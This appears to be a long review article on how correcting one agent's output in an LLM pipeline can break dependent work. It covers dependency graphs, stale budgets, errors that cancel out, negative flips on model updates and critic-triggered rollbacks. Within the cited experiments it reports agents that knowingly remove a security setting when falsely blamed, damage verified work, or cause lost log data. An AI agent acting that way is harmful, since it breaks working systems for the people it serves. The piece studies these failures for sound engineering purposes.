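# Cascading side effects of correcting one agent's output in a pipeline

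## What it means to correct one agent in a pipeline

An agent is a program that takes an input and passes on a result or takes an action. Most agents now combine a large language model (LLM), a neural network trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next, with software that lets the model use tools, keep notes and act on other systems. A pipeline is a set of agents in which some use others' outputs as inputs. For example, one agent might search a company's records, another compute figures from the search results, and a third write up the figures. If somebody then corrects the search results, the figures and the write-up may already be based on the old version. A correction can therefore be right and still leave the pipeline in a worse state than before.

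Definitions of "agent" vary. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) reserves the word for systems that decide adaptively what to do instead of following a set plan. Anthropic's guide *Building effective agents* similarly separates agents, which direct their own process, from workflows, which follow paths fixed in advance by a programmer. In the simplest workflow, called prompt chaining, each model call processes the output of the previous one, and the programmer can add a check between calls. Here, "pipeline" covers both workflows and groups of agents, because correcting one output can leave the work that depends on it out of date just as easily in a fixed chain as in a team of self-directed agents.

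### Drawing the pipeline as a graph

A directed graph, a set of points joined by arrows, shows which agent depends on which. *Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026), a paper about the agents that banks keep on their books, makes each agent a point and draws an arrow from one agent to another when the second consumes the first one's output or calls it as a tool. An agent is upstream of every agent that can be reached from it by following the arrows, directly or through others, and those agents are downstream of it. This only works if no path of arrows returns to its start. Real agents do work in loops, so the paper gives a looping agent a separate point for each pass.

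Suppose true demand for a product is 1,000 units, but a forecaster agent predicts 1,200. A purchaser drafts an order for 1,200 units, a budgeter prices the draft at $10 a unit, the purchaser sends the order to the supplier, and a writer reports to management. In a diagram of this pipeline, the purchaser has two points because it acts twice. Arrows run from the forecast to the draft order, then to the budget, the sent order and the report. Two more run directly from the forecast and the budget to the report, because the writer quotes both. If nobody intervenes, the company buys 1,200 units for $12,000, and the figures in the report are all too high but consistent with one another.

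An arrow between two steps should mean that the second relied on the first, not just that it ran later. *GRADE* (2026), a scheme for drawing agent systems as graphs, records the order of steps in one layer and what each step relied on in another. In a programming example from *Tracking State Footprints* (2026), one task changes a piece of code and removes a stored value in the process. A later task starts only after the first has ended, as scheduled, but the work still fails. The survey *Graph-Mediated Large Language Model Systems in the Agentic Era* (2026) notes that reads, writes and outside effects can create dependencies that no plan records. Suppose the forecaster also saved its 1,200 in a shared spreadsheet, and a warehouse agent used that figure to reserve shelf space. A correction that follows only the planned arrows would not reach the warehouse agent.

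In tests, plans often came out wrong after a correction when the dependency graph was missing arrows. Retinraj (2026), in *When Facts Change, Which Decisions Break?*, gave two LLMs workflows in purchasing, scheduling and resource allocation, revised the underlying facts, and had each model redo only the decisions that a dependency graph flagged. A plan counted as correct only if every decision in it was correct. On a subset of 30 workflows, graphs extracted from the agents' reading logs gave correct plans 88.3% of the time with one model and 70.8% with the other. When the review stopped at decisions that used the changed fact directly, the figure fell to 9.2% for both. With about 30% of the recorded dependencies deleted, no plan was correct.

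### Forms of correction

A correction is a change that a person, a checking program or another agent makes to an agent's output or latest action to fix it. Suppose a checker notices the forecast of 1,200. It can replace the figure with 1,000. It can block the figure, so that the purchaser waits or goes on without a forecast. It can undo the forecaster's last step and let the forecaster try again, which might produce 1,000, 950 or 1,200 again. Or it can let the 1,200 through with a warning that it looks too high, and the purchaser has to decide what to do about the warning.

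In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) tested two ways to correct an agent working alone. When a second model predicted failure, their system either undid the agent's latest action and let it retry, or let the action stand and added a warning message. Undoing an action requires a saved earlier state, which is scarce. In *Always-On Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) surveyed 435 works on agents with lasting memory and found a rollback mechanism of any kind in only 27.

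A correction meant to replace a false output can end up closer to blocking it. Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, built a four-agent pipeline for financial reports and added a check after each handoff that flagged false figures and passed on the right ones as annotations. In 87 of 266 interventions, the false figure disappeared but the next agent did not carry the right one forward, so the report was missing a number.

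A component update replaces an agent with a better version, for example by putting a new model behind the forecaster. Unlike a correction, which changes one output in one run, an update changes every later forecast, including those that would have been fine. It can also disrupt downstream agents that were suited to the old model's typical outputs, or expose errors that used to cancel out. Reid and colleagues warn that a new model version can change the behaviour of a whole multi-agent system, and they recommend re-testing any updated agent. The agents downstream of it also need re-testing, because they depend on its output.

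### One correction at three moments

Somebody now replaces the forecast of 1,200 with the correct figure of 1,000. The results depend on when they do this. The table shows the state just after the change, before anyone repairs anything else.

| When the forecast becomes 1,000 | Order | Budget | What no longer fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 1,200 units | $12,000 | Nothing, though every figure is too high |
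| Before the handoff | 1,000 units | $10,000 | Nothing |
| After the budget is written | 1,200 units, in draft | $12,000 | The forecast against the draft and the budget |
| After the order is placed | 1,200 units, with the supplier | $12,000 | The forecast against a real debt |

Before the handoff, the purchaser never sees the wrong number, and the run goes exactly as if the forecaster had been right.

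After the budget step, the writer receives the corrected demand of 1,000 units and a cost of $12,000 based on the old forecast. If it divides one by the other, it reports a price of $12 a unit, an error that wasn't in the pipeline before the forecast was fixed. Ding and colleagues describe the same problem in agents' memories, where a corrected fact can sit beside conclusions drawn from its old version because most systems treat an update as a local edit. In this example the error is easy to fix because nothing has left the company yet, so the purchaser and the budgeter can redo their steps.

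Once the supplier has the order, rerunning the later agents on the corrected forecast does damage. The recomputed budget would be $10,000, but the company owes $12,000, so the budget would no longer match the bill. Rerunning the purchaser could be worse, since it might send a second order for 1,000 units on top of the first, leaving the company with 2,200 units on the way and a bill for $22,000. The company instead needs to ask the supplier to take 200 units off the order, and the budget should stay at $12,000 until the supplier agrees.

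Corrections sometimes arrive in the middle of the work. In *REVISE*, Qi, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined 5,825 sessions in which people worked with coding agents and found 118 where work was in progress or completed while a later message from the user was waiting to be delivered. They read 30 of these events by hand and judged 20 to be genuine revisions of earlier instructions. Of those 20, ten mainly called for redoing everything from the point of conflict onward, six appeared to leave a separate branch of the work untouched, and three affected the whole chain. They chose the sample to build categories, not to estimate frequencies, and they caution that a branch that looks independent in a log may depend on something the log does not show. Most of these sessions also involved a user changing a request, which is looser than correcting an error, but they still show that the awkward timings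 in the table occur in practice.

### Blast radius

The blast radius of a correction is the set of downstream outputs and actions that it changes. The way to find it is a paired run: the same task with and without the correction, all else equal. If *D* is everything downstream of the corrected agent, and *x* and *x′* are the results at a point *v* without and with the correction, then

*B* = { *v* in *D* : *x′*(*v*) ≠ *x*(*v*) }

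and the harmful part of *B* contains the points where *x′*(*v*) is worse than *x*(*v*).

Narayanan and Nagaraj use the term more broadly, for everything downstream of a failed agent. In their scheme, everything downstream is affected by design, because a failure blocks every agent that depends on the failed one. In their simulation of 17 agents, one failure blocked six others and left ten running. For a correction, the downstream outputs are only the most that could need changing. *Change-Provenant Supervision* (2026) reports a test that used dependency records to find the stored outputs that amendments to rules could affect. Of the 56 outputs flagged, 40 needed new content and 16 were still valid. *Impact Is Not Invalidation* (2026) found a wider gap in a study of changes to software. A selection tool caught all the falsified claims it tracked, but only 41% of the claims it flagged had been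 falsified.

The size of a correction's blast radius is a poor measure of harm. When the correction comes before the handoff, it changes everything downstream, and all of those changes should happen. The order should fall to 1,000 units and the budget to $10,000. When the correction comes after the budget and nobody redoes the middle steps, the only change may be to one sentence in the report, and that sentence is false. The stale budget of $12,000 is not in the blast radius because the correction didn't change it. Measuring harm therefore requires looking for changes that should have happened but didn't, as well as counting those that did. Retinraj does this by comparing every stored decision with the right answer under the new facts, whether or not the agent touched it.

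### Right corrections and mistaken ones

All of this assumed that the checker was right to change the forecast to 1,000. Suppose instead that the forecaster had correctly said 1,000 from the start and a faulty checker changed it to 1,200. The company again ends up with 200 units too many, but this time because the correction was wrong. A better checker would prevent that error, though it would not help with a stale budget, which results from a correct change to the forecast.

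Mistaken corrections can do damage. Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *You're Right, Let Me Fix It*, built 365 tasks in which an agent's work had been verified as correct when a message falsely blamed it for a later problem. The agent could not access the facts that would have settled the matter, so the sensible response was to keep the work and ask for evidence. In one task, a manager blamed a website's certificate setting for a mismatch. The agent worked out that removing the setting would disable secure connections to the site, and removed it anyway. The researchers then replayed 60 connections, all of which succeed with the setting in place and fail without it. The worst of the 14 models damaged correct work in 60.06% of runs. This figure covers only false accusations and does not measure how often true ones cause harm.

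*Estimation of Propagated Risk in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) distinguishes an upstream error that spreads, an upstream error that a later agent corrects, and a correct answer that a later agent wrongly overrides. A fourth case, which researchers have studied far less, is a valid correction that makes something else worse.

### Why this is not ordinary error propagation

Much of the literature on cascades is about wrong outputs that spread because nobody corrects them. In a typical example, invented by Reid and colleagues, a forecasting agent misreads 10.5K units as 105K. Other agents buy materials, rearrange the factory and book trucks for ten times the real demand before a manager notices. Singh and Pawar tracked such errors in an experiment. In their example, a false cost of $71.2 billion (the true cost was $63.1 billion) leads to a computed rise of 8.3%, then a paragraph about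 cost pressures, then a conclusion that a reviewing agent approves. They planted 346 false figures, and the share that a checking model could spot fell from 72.0% in the first agent's output to 50.9% in the last agent's.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) traced failed runs to their origins and found a median of five recorded steps between the original fault and its visible symptom. *From Local Errors to System Failures* (2026) presents a model that uses the measured responses of individual agents to predict a system's exposure to spreading errors. *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (2026) cites several other studies showing that errors spread through multi-agent systems, then asks why the receiving agents fail to stop them.

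Propagation studies typically compare a run that contains an error with a run that is right from the start. The effect of a correction is instead the difference between a run that keeps the error and a run in which it is removed partway. If the correction comes before the handoff, the corrected run is the same as the clean run, so propagation studies show the benefit of the correction fairly directly. If it comes later, the two runs differ. For example, a pipeline with a forecast of 1,000 and a budget of $12,000 matches neither the clean run nor the uncorrected one, and an experiment that never corrects anything never produces it. Propagation studies can still show how much work builds on an error before anyone sees it, which bears on how much a late correction has to disturb.

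Each kind of evidence about corrections is incomplete. Mathematical models can establish that fixing one part may hurt the whole, and under what conditions, but not how often those conditions hold. Experiments on single agents, like that of Vasudev and colleagues, run the same tasks with and without an intervention and count both the failures it rescues and the successes it spoils. They can show that an intervention disrupts the agent that receives it, but not that the disruption spreads, because they have no downstream agents. Experiments with handoffs between agents address the question most directly, but they use small tasks where the researchers know the right answer in advance, as do tests of gates and rollback. Stock exchanges and cloud services provide evidence of effects spreading where the stakes are real, but among traders and servers instead of LLM agents. They also lack a paired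 run for comparison, since nobody can repeat a trading day without the trading halt.

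## Theory: how improving one part can make the whole worse

Engineers who built systems out of trained models met this problem before anyone chained LLM agents together. In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), Sculley, Holt and colleagues described one difficulty of maintaining such systems as "changing anything changes everything". A trained model weighs its inputs against one another, so when the values of one input shift, the best weights for all the others can shift too. In ordinary software, a programmer can specify what a component should do and replace it with any other that does the same. Engineers use machine learning where nobody can write that specification, so downstream models are fitted to whatever the upstream model produces, including its mistakes.

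### Errors that cancel

Suppose the forecaster from the earlier example always overestimates demand by 20%, so it predicts 1,200 units when demand is 1,000. Over many orders, the purchaser has adapted by cutting every forecast by one sixth, so it orders the correct 1,000 units. A checker now corrects the forecast to 1,000. The purchaser still cuts it by one sixth and orders 833. Removing the 200-unit error in the forecast has created a 167-unit shortfall in the order.

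If the forecaster multiplies true demand by *a* and the purchaser multiplies the forecast by *b*, the order is *ab* times demand. The order is right whenever *ab* = 1, as it is with *a* = 1.2 and *b* = 5/6. Correcting the forecaster so that *a* = 1, without changing *b*, reduces the order to 5/6 of demand. A partial correction causes a smaller shortfall. If demand is 1,000 and the forecast is corrected only to 1,100, the order is 917.

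Sculley and colleagues describe the same situation in general terms. A model fits itself to a badly calibrated signal, somebody quietly fixes the signal, and the model's results suddenly change. Teams also build this arrangement on purpose. A team that has a model for one problem and needs an answer to a slightly different one trains a small second model to adjust the first one's output, and other teams then stack further adjustments on top. Sculley and colleagues call this a "correction cascade", where "correction" means a standing adjustment, like the purchaser's cut, and not a change to a single output. It can end in an "improvement deadlock", in which making any one model more accurate makes the system worse. To repair the forecaster safely, the company would have to change the purchaser at the same time and find every other agent that reads the forecast, including unrecorded ones like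 the warehouse agent with its shared spreadsheet.

The paper contains no measurements of this. *On AI Safety and Security Technical Debt in Engineering AI-Enabled Systems*, a review of the field by Tukur, Adeyemo and colleagues (2026), classes it as a conceptual essay based on experience at Google. The paper is good evidence that engineers meet the problem, but not of how often.

### Repairing an image-captioning system by hand

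Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2017), in *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*, measured the effect of improving individual parts of a system that captions photographs in three steps. A visual detector lists what is in the picture, using a vocabulary of 1,000 words. A language model turns the listed words into 500 candidate captions without access to the picture. A reranker then picks the caption that best matches the picture.

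The researchers wanted to know which component was most worth improving, without building the improved versions. They hired online workers to correct a component's output by hand, fed the corrected output back into the system, and ran the remaining steps. Other workers rated the captions before and after. The aim was to simulate better components, but because nothing was retrained between the two runs, the procedure was very close to a paired run of a correction. The table gives the share of 1,000 test images that ended up with a satisfactory caption.

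| What the workers corrected | Satisfactory captions |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 57.8% |
| Detector: objects only | 69.1% |
| Detector: activities only | 57.1% |
| Detector: objects and activities | 68.0% |
| Language model | 59.3% |
| Reranker | 73.6% |
| All three components | 86.9% |

Most corrections helped. The full detector, language-model and reranker fixes raised the number of satisfactory captions by about 18%, 3% and 27% respectively, relative to the starting figure. The exception was correcting activities, which on its own lowered the number by seven per thousand images. That drop is small enough to be noise in the ratings, but adding the activity corrections to the object corrections also lowered the number, by eleven. Nushi and colleagues trace the problem to the language model, which often could not build a sensible sentence around the right verb and in one case produced "A woman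 holding an office".

In another case, the detector had wrongly listed a computer in a picture of a teddy bear wearing glasses. Correcting the word list made the caption worse because the language model could not use the corrected version. It gave a low probability to a teddy bear wearing glasses, so it produced a sentence about a person instead.

Fixing the reranker gave the largest gain. It was the last step, so no later component could undo its corrections. The system's designers had expected the detector to matter more. Correcting all three components together gained 29.1 percentage points, slightly more than the sum of the separate gains, 27.5 points.

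In *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality*, Levy, Shlomov and Choshen (2026) found that combined improvements usually gained less than their separate results predicted in the systems they tested. In retrieval-augmented generation, a program searches a collection of documents and an LLM answers from what it finds. Based on their separate gains, the three techniques that most improved the search should together have raised a standard ranking score by 46.6%, but a pipeline that combined them gained only 17.2%. Across 17 combinations, the median shortfall was 41%. One reason is that two techniques can do the same job. For example, a step that reorders the search results already does some of the filtering that another change would provide. The combined pipeline still beat the one it replaced, so a shortfall is much milder than making the whole pipeline worse. But a component's score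 in isolation is a poor guide to how much it will improve the pipeline.

### Self-defeating improvements

In the cancelling example, the company could solve its problem by letting the purchaser learn from the corrected forecasts. The purchaser would find that they matched demand and stop cutting them. In *Fixes That Fail*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021) asked whether an improvement can still do harm after this kind of relearning. They call an update a self-defeating improvement if the new upstream model does better than the old one on its own test, but at least one downstream model does worse than before on its own test, even after it is retrained on the new outputs. The tests stay the same throughout.

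To see where such harm can come from, they split the downstream model's error into parts. Let *v* be the upstream model and *w* the downstream one, and let *L*(*w*, *v*) be the average error of *w* when it works from the output of *v*. Three other quantities serve as reference points:

- *L*\* is the lowest error that any system could reach on the task.
- *A*(*v*) is the lowest error that any downstream model at all could reach using the output of *v*.
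- *C*(*v*) is the lowest error that a downstream model of the type in use could reach, for example the best straight-line rule if the model can only draw straight lines.

Then

*L*(*w*, *v*) − *L*\* = [*A*(*v*) − *L*\*] + [*C*(*v*) − *A*(*v*)] + [*L*(*w*, *v*) − *C*(*v*)]

The brackets are, in order, the upstream error, the downstream approximation error and the downstream estimation error. If the left side increases after an update, at least one bracket must have increased.

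**Upstream error** is the part of the error that no downstream model could avoid, because the upstream output lacks something the task needs. It can rise when the two models are scored on different things. Wu and colleagues give the example of a model that learns to tell cats from dogs and passes its internal description of each picture to a second model, which tells breeds of dog apart. An update might make all dogs look alike in these descriptions, which would help the first model separate cats from dogs but remove the breed information the second model needs.

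**Downstream approximation error** arises when the upstream output contains the necessary information but the downstream model is the wrong type to use it. In a diagram by Wu and colleagues, an upstream model places points on a plane and a downstream model separates them into two classes with a straight line. After the upstream model is updated, the points lie closer to their true positions, but the border between the classes has become curved, so no straight line can separate them.

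The same thing can happen to the purchaser. Suppose demand is 1,000 units every week and the purchaser can only multiply each forecast by a fixed number. The old forecaster always predicted 1,200, so multiplying by 5/6 made every order right. A new forecaster predicts 1,000 in ordinary weeks and 1,300 in holiday weeks, which are one week in ten. This cuts the average error from 200 units to 30, but no single multiplier turns both 1,000 and 1,300 into 1,000, so some orders will now be wrong however the company retunes the purchaser.

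**Downstream estimation error** is the gap between the downstream model that training produced and the best one of its type. Suppose the company lets the purchaser use a calendar, so it could learn to subtract 300 in holiday weeks. If the purchaser's records of the new forecaster cover only six ordinary weeks, it can't learn that rule from them. Wu and colleagues illustrate this with six training examples and a model that can fit simple curves. The update makes the ideal curve more complicated, and six examples are no longer enough to determine it. More data would remove this kind of harm but would not help the breed classifier.

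### Two upstream models

A downstream model often draws on several sources, and the best version of one source then depends on what the others provide. For this case, Wu and colleagues divide the upstream error further. One part, the upstream compatibility error, is the loss caused by a poor match between one source and the other. Updating one model can increase this error even if the other model doesn't change.

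Suppose two agents each predict whether demand will exceed 1,000. One is always right. The other says yes only when demand will exceed 1,050, so it is wrong when demand falls between 1,000 and 1,050. A purchaser that receives both answers can tell whether demand will be below, within or above that range, because the agents disagree only within it. Correcting the second agent makes the two always agree, so the purchaser can no longer tell whether demand above 1,000 will also exceed 1,050. Retraining the purchaser cannot restore this distinction, because neither answer contains the information.

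Wu and colleagues also show a case in which two models make opposite mistakes and a downstream model relies on that pattern to produce perfect results. When an update removes one model's mistakes, the downstream results are no longer perfect. The researchers admit that such examples can look contrived, but argue that the conditions for them exist in real systems. Their example is a pair of models that predict whether someone will click on an advertisement and whether they will buy the product. The two outputs are related because a purchase requires a click. Sculley and colleagues had made a similar point about systems that combine several models' predictions. Such systems often work because the models make unrelated mistakes, so improving one model can make the combination less accurate if its remaining mistakes are more like the others'.

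### The driving experiment

Wu and colleagues then looked for self-defeating improvements in a realistic system of the kind a self-driving car might use. The system estimates distances from a pair of cameras, turns the estimates into a 3D point cloud, and passes the cloud to two detectors, one for cars and one for pedestrians.

The distance estimates come from disparity, which is how far an object shifts between the left and right images. Nearby objects shift much more than distant ones. Depth equals a constant divided by disparity, so a small disparity error causes a depth error that grows roughly with the square of the distance. The same disparity error causes about four times as much depth error at 40 metres as at 20.

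The researchers trained one version of the estimator to minimise errors in depth and a second to minimise errors in disparity. The second did better on disparity, with an average error of 1.21 against 1.28 for the first. The researchers then trained two kinds of detector, Point-RCNN and Frustum PointNet, on the output of each estimator. The table shows average precision in three dimensions, a score out of 100 that is higher when a detector finds more objects with fewer false alarms.

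| Task | Detector | With the original estimator | With the improved estimator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | Point-RCNN | 39.91 | 38.75 |
| Cars | Frustum PointNet | 33.64 | 32.78 |
| Pedestrians | Point-RCNN | 34.42 | 27.64 |
| Pedestrians | Frustum PointNet | 43.02 | 43.10 |
| Pedestrians, trained on nearby ones only | Point-RCNN | 30.53 | 34.20 |
| Pedestrians, trained on nearby ones only | Frustum PointNet | 44.10 | 46.14 |

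Car detection got slightly worse with both designs. Pedestrian detection got much worse with Point-RCNN. With Frustum PointNet, pedestrian detection hardly changed on this score, but it fell from 50.49 to 48.29 when the researchers scored positions as seen from above.

The estimator's training goal probably caused the losses on cars. The original estimator had a disparity error of 1.32 within 20 metres and about 1.1 beyond that, where precision matters most for depth. The new one had an error of about 1.2 at every distance, so it was more accurate close to the camera but less accurate further away. Most cars are fairly far away, so the upstream error in the decomposition rose. The losses are only about one point each and have no error bars, so the car result is suggestive rather than conclusive.

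This explanation cannot work for pedestrians. The test counted only pedestrians within 20 metres, where the new estimator was better, so the detector should have received better information about the people it had to find. Wu and colleagues suspected that the problem came from training the detector on distant pedestrians as well. Those pedestrians' shapes in the point cloud had become noisier, which may have made it harder for the detector to learn what a pedestrian looks like at any distance. To check, they removed all pedestrians beyond 20 metres from the training data, and the new estimator then beat the old one with both detectors.

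The harm to pedestrian detection therefore came from a downstream error, the detector's failure to use what it received. Fixing it required a change to the detector's training, whereas car detection probably needs an estimator with a different goal. With the new estimator and the reduced training data, Point-RCNN scored 34.20, slightly below its original 34.42. Only Frustum PointNet scored higher than it had originally. Both detectors were also no longer trained on distant pedestrians, whom a real car would need to detect too.

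### Updates that keep old successes

People also adapt to a model's mistakes. In *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (2019), Bansal, Nushi and colleagues studied people who make decisions after reviewing an AI system's advice, in areas such as healthcare and criminal justice. To do this well, a person has to learn where the system tends to fail. An update that makes the system more accurate on average can still worsen the team's results if the updated system fails where the person has learned to trust it.

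Suppose a diagnostic tool is wrong about 10 patients in 100, all of them elderly, and a doctor has learned to check its advice for elderly patients, so together they make no mistakes. A new version is wrong about only 5 patients, but 4 of them are young. The doctor still checks only the elderly patients, so 4 mistakes get through. To prevent this, Bansal and colleagues proposed penalising the new version during training for errors that the old version did not make.

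Later research uses the term "negative flip" for a case that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. *RAGFlip* (Irankhah and Arif, 2026) credits the definition to Yan and colleagues (2021). The negative flip rate is the number of negative flips divided by the number of cases the old version got right. It has the same form as the disruption rate of a correction.

Negative flips are common even in updates that clearly raise average accuracy. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, compared six pairs of older and newer open models. Average accuracy rose by between 4 and 29 percentage points. On one set of programming problems, the older models solved between 43 and 125, and each newer model failed between 10 and 17 of the problems its predecessor had solved. In another example, Qwen2.5 correctly chose the blue whale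 as the loudest animal on Earth, but its successor chose the howler monkey. These models are small and date from 2023 to 2025, but newer commercial models show the same pattern. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) covers LLMs that judge whether a document is relevant to a search. Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite got 5.7% of the judgments wrong that version 3.1 had got right. For an upgrade from Gemini 2.5 Flash to 3.5, the rate was 4.8% with one prompt and 11.5% with another, so it depends on the prompt as well as the models.

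*Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) summarises the main ways to reduce flips. Developers can train the new model partly to imitate the old one, combine several models, or keep the old model running and choose between the two answers case by case. Each of these can lose some of the update's benefit. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) notes that, in models that sort inputs into categories, protecting the old categories can make the model worse at learning new ones.

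Irankhah and Arif measured this trade-off in search programs. They replaced a standard keyword search with three newer programs that match text by learned similarity of meaning or learned word weights. Across 3,452 questions, one newer program found a relevant passage in its top ten results for 1,274 questions where the keyword search had failed, and missed one for 97 where the keyword search had succeeded. Merging the two programs' rankings reduced the losses from 97 to 23, but also reduced the net gain from 1,177 questions to 873. On a different set of questions, a merged ranking reduced the losses and increased the net gain, so whether reducing losses also reduces the net gain depends on the material.

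It is hard to identify which risky cases to send back to the old model. Sheng and Lu found that a new model's low confidence predicted flips well on multiple-choice questions, but only when they limited the test to questions the old model had answered correctly. In practice, nobody knows which questions those are, and without that information the signal's score on one benchmark fell from 0.82–0.85 to 0.59–0.63, where 0.5 is chance. When they sent the riskiest 10% of cases to the old model, one of the three examples they discuss showed a clear net gain, of 1.8 percentage points.

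These methods preserve what a single model already gets right. *Optimas* (2025) works on the whole pipeline. It learns a separate score for each component, designed so that raising that score also raises the performance of the whole system. If the learned scores are accurate, they address the mismatch between component and system goals behind the car-detection result.

### From retrained models to corrected agents

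Most of this theory is about component updates, after which the downstream models can usually be retrained, but nobody retrains the downstream agents after a one-off correction to an LLM agent's output.

A valid correction is safer than a model update because it changes only an output that was wrong, whereas an update can also cause negative flips by changing outputs that were already right. Any harm from a valid correction must therefore arise downstream of the corrected agent, so the flip rates of model updates can't be used to estimate how often valid corrections do damage.

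The lack of retraining works in the other direction. When *w* stays fixed, the decomposition still holds as arithmetic, but the last bracket means something different. With retraining, it measures how far the newly trained model falls short of the best one of its type, while without retraining it also includes the effect of every adjustment *w* made to suit the old output. In the cancelling example, the corrected forecast contains all the information the purchaser needs, and a purchaser of the same type that did not cut forecasts would order the right amount, so the last bracket accounts for the whole shortage of 167 units. Wu and colleagues' definition would not count this case as self-defeating, because retraining removes the harm, but a company that corrects a single forecast without retraining the purchaser still suffers all of it.

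Occasional retraining would not necessarily solve this either. Suppose a checker corrects one forecast in ten without marking which, and the company retunes the purchaser to minimize its squared errors. The best fixed cut is then about 15.5%. When true demand is 1,000, the purchaser orders 1,014 units after an uncorrected forecast and 845 after a corrected one. Both orders are wrong, and the one based on the corrected forecast is still further off. If the checker marked its corrections, the purchaser could use the marks to get both orders right.

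The upstream and approximation errors carry over more directly. A checker might replace a forecast of "between 900 and 1,300" with the single figure 1,000. That could be more accurate by the checker's standard, but the purchaser needed the range to decide how much spare stock to hold, and no downstream agent could recover it from the new figure. The captioning system shows approximation error, since its language model could not make a good caption from a correct word list. An LLM agent can also receive a right answer that it is unable to use. Compatibility errors carry over as well. One agent says yes only above 1,050, so it wrongly says no when demand is 1,020. If someone corrects just that answer to a yes, the purchaser will treat two yeses as very high demand and order too much.

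There is some direct evidence of how an unchanged LLM performs when its source improves. Irankhah and Arif had the same small model, Qwen2.5-7B, answer questions using search results from the old and new programs. When the new search had lost the relevant passages, between 15% and 21% of the answers, depending on the search program, went from right to wrong. The share is low mainly because the model had already been getting most of these questions wrong. Where it had been right, it became wrong in 76 of 79 cases across the three programs. These losses were between 0.29% and 0.51% of all the questions the old search had served well. They also tested questions for which both searches had found a relevant passage. With one of the new programs, the model lost 9 of its 29 right answers but gained 14 others. Some of those 9 may still reflect missing information, because the questions need more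 than one passage and a search counted as successful if it found just one.

It is also unclear whether LLM agents form habits around one another's mistakes. A model that has never worked with the forecaster has no reason to cut the forecaster's figures by one sixth, but it could pick up the habit without retraining, since LLMs also adapt to the text in their context. *New Model, Old Habits* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers swapped the model behind an agent between sessions and gave the new model its predecessor's history. The new model performed differently than it did with its own history, and weaker models generally did better with a stronger model's history. This is consistent with models copying behaviour from the record, although the experiments do not establish that copying caused the change. A purchaser with a long record of past orders in its context could pick up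 the one-sixth cut in the same way.

Engineers can also introduce this habit themselves. If the forecaster runs high the whole time they are adjusting the purchaser's instructions to make its orders look right, the instructions will end up compensating for the high forecasts. They might even include an explicit rule to cut forecasts. Correcting a single forecast doesn't change those instructions.

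Training LLM agents as a team creates a similar dependence. *TeamTR* (Xie, Liu and colleagues, 2026) analyses teams whose agents take turns adding to a shared transcript, so updating one agent changes the transcripts the others work from. If engineers update the agents one after another but keep training on transcripts recorded at the start, the second agent learns from data that is one update out of date, the third from data that is two updates out of date, and so on. For *n* agents, the total mismatch is *n*(*n* − 1)/2 updates, which grows with the square of the team's size. Recording new transcripts after each update prevents this build-up, and the remaining penalty grows only in proportion to *n*. These are upper limits on the loss, not measurements of it. Xie and colleagues also note that the team can get worse when someone swaps in a new agent, and that their guarantee covers only the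 training after the swap. A one-off correction has no training after it, so the downstream agents have to handle the unfamiliar input without having adapted to it.

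## Experiments on correcting a single LLM agent while it works

An LLM agent working alone resembles a pipeline in that its later steps depend on its earlier ones. The agent reads the result of each action, adds both to a running record, and uses that record to choose its next action. If somebody undoes an action or attaches a warning to it, every later step starts from a different record, much as the purchaser and the budgeter start from a different forecast after the checker changes it.

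The comparison leaves out the handoff between agents. A lone agent can see the original task, its own reasoning and the correction, but a downstream agent may receive only a result or an instruction, so doubts can be lost. In one case from Mao and colleagues, a notice reported that a logging server was losing some data, but the vendor had already closed the older server it replaced. One agent passed this on to a helper, which kept the newer server. An agent running a different model wrongly assumed that the older server still worked and told its helper to switch back. The helper switched, and all 156,360 log entries that the researchers replayed were lost.

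Single-agent experiments also provide little evidence about stale work. Undoing an agent's latest action leaves no outdated budget behind, because nothing has used its result yet. Any harm must come from how the agent behaves afterwards.

### A critic that predicts failure well

Vasudev and colleagues trained a small LLM, which they call a critic, to predict whether an agent's run would fail. They trained it on 7,636 recorded steps, each labelled with the final outcome of its run. On tasks it had not seen, the critic had an AUROC of 0.94, meaning that it would rate a random sample from a failed run as riskier than one from a successful run 94% of the time. Guessing would score 0.5.

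The critic then watched agents at work. When it put the risk of failure above 60%, the system undid the latest action or attached a warning, as described earlier. It could intervene up to three times per task. The researchers tried both methods with the critic's raw estimates and with estimates adjusted for overconfidence, which made four variants. They tested three agents, each built on a different open model, on three benchmarks:

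- HotPotQA, from which they took 100 questions that require facts from more than one article
- GAIA, from which they took 30 assistant tasks that involve web browsing and other tools
- ALFWorld, from which they took 202 household tasks in a text simulation

| Benchmark | Agent | Success alone | Success with the four variants | Change with the best variant (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA | Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% | 49.7–54.7% | −2.3 |
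| HotPotQA | GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 66.7–70.3% | 0.0 |
| HotPotQA | MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | 34.7–38.5% | −25.5 |
| GAIA | Qwen-3-8B | 18.9% | 8.9–14.5% | −4.4 |
| GAIA | GLM-4.7 | 34.4% | 23.3–31.1% | −3.3 |
| GAIA | MiniMax-M2.1 | 46.7% | 12.2–16.7% | −30.0 |
| ALFWorld | Qwen-3-8B | 5.8% | 6.9–8.6% | +2.8 |
| ALFWorld | GLM-4.7 | 14.7% | 13.4–15.8% | +1.1 |
| ALFWorld | MiniMax-M2.1 | 16.1% | 15.3–16.6% | +0.5 |

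On HotPotQA and GAIA, no variant beat the agent working alone, and only one matched it. On ALFWorld, where the agents nearly always failed, nine of the twelve combinations of agent and variant did slightly better than the agent alone.

Many of these differences are too small to trust individually. Vasudev and colleagues calculate that the experiment could reliably detect changes of about 5 points on HotPotQA, 12 on GAIA and 4 on ALFWorld. MiniMax's losses are far larger than these thresholds. Qwen's gain of 2.8 points on ALFWorld passed a significance test, but the researchers treat it as a sign of the effect's direction rather than a precise estimate of its size.

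### When interventions do more good than harm

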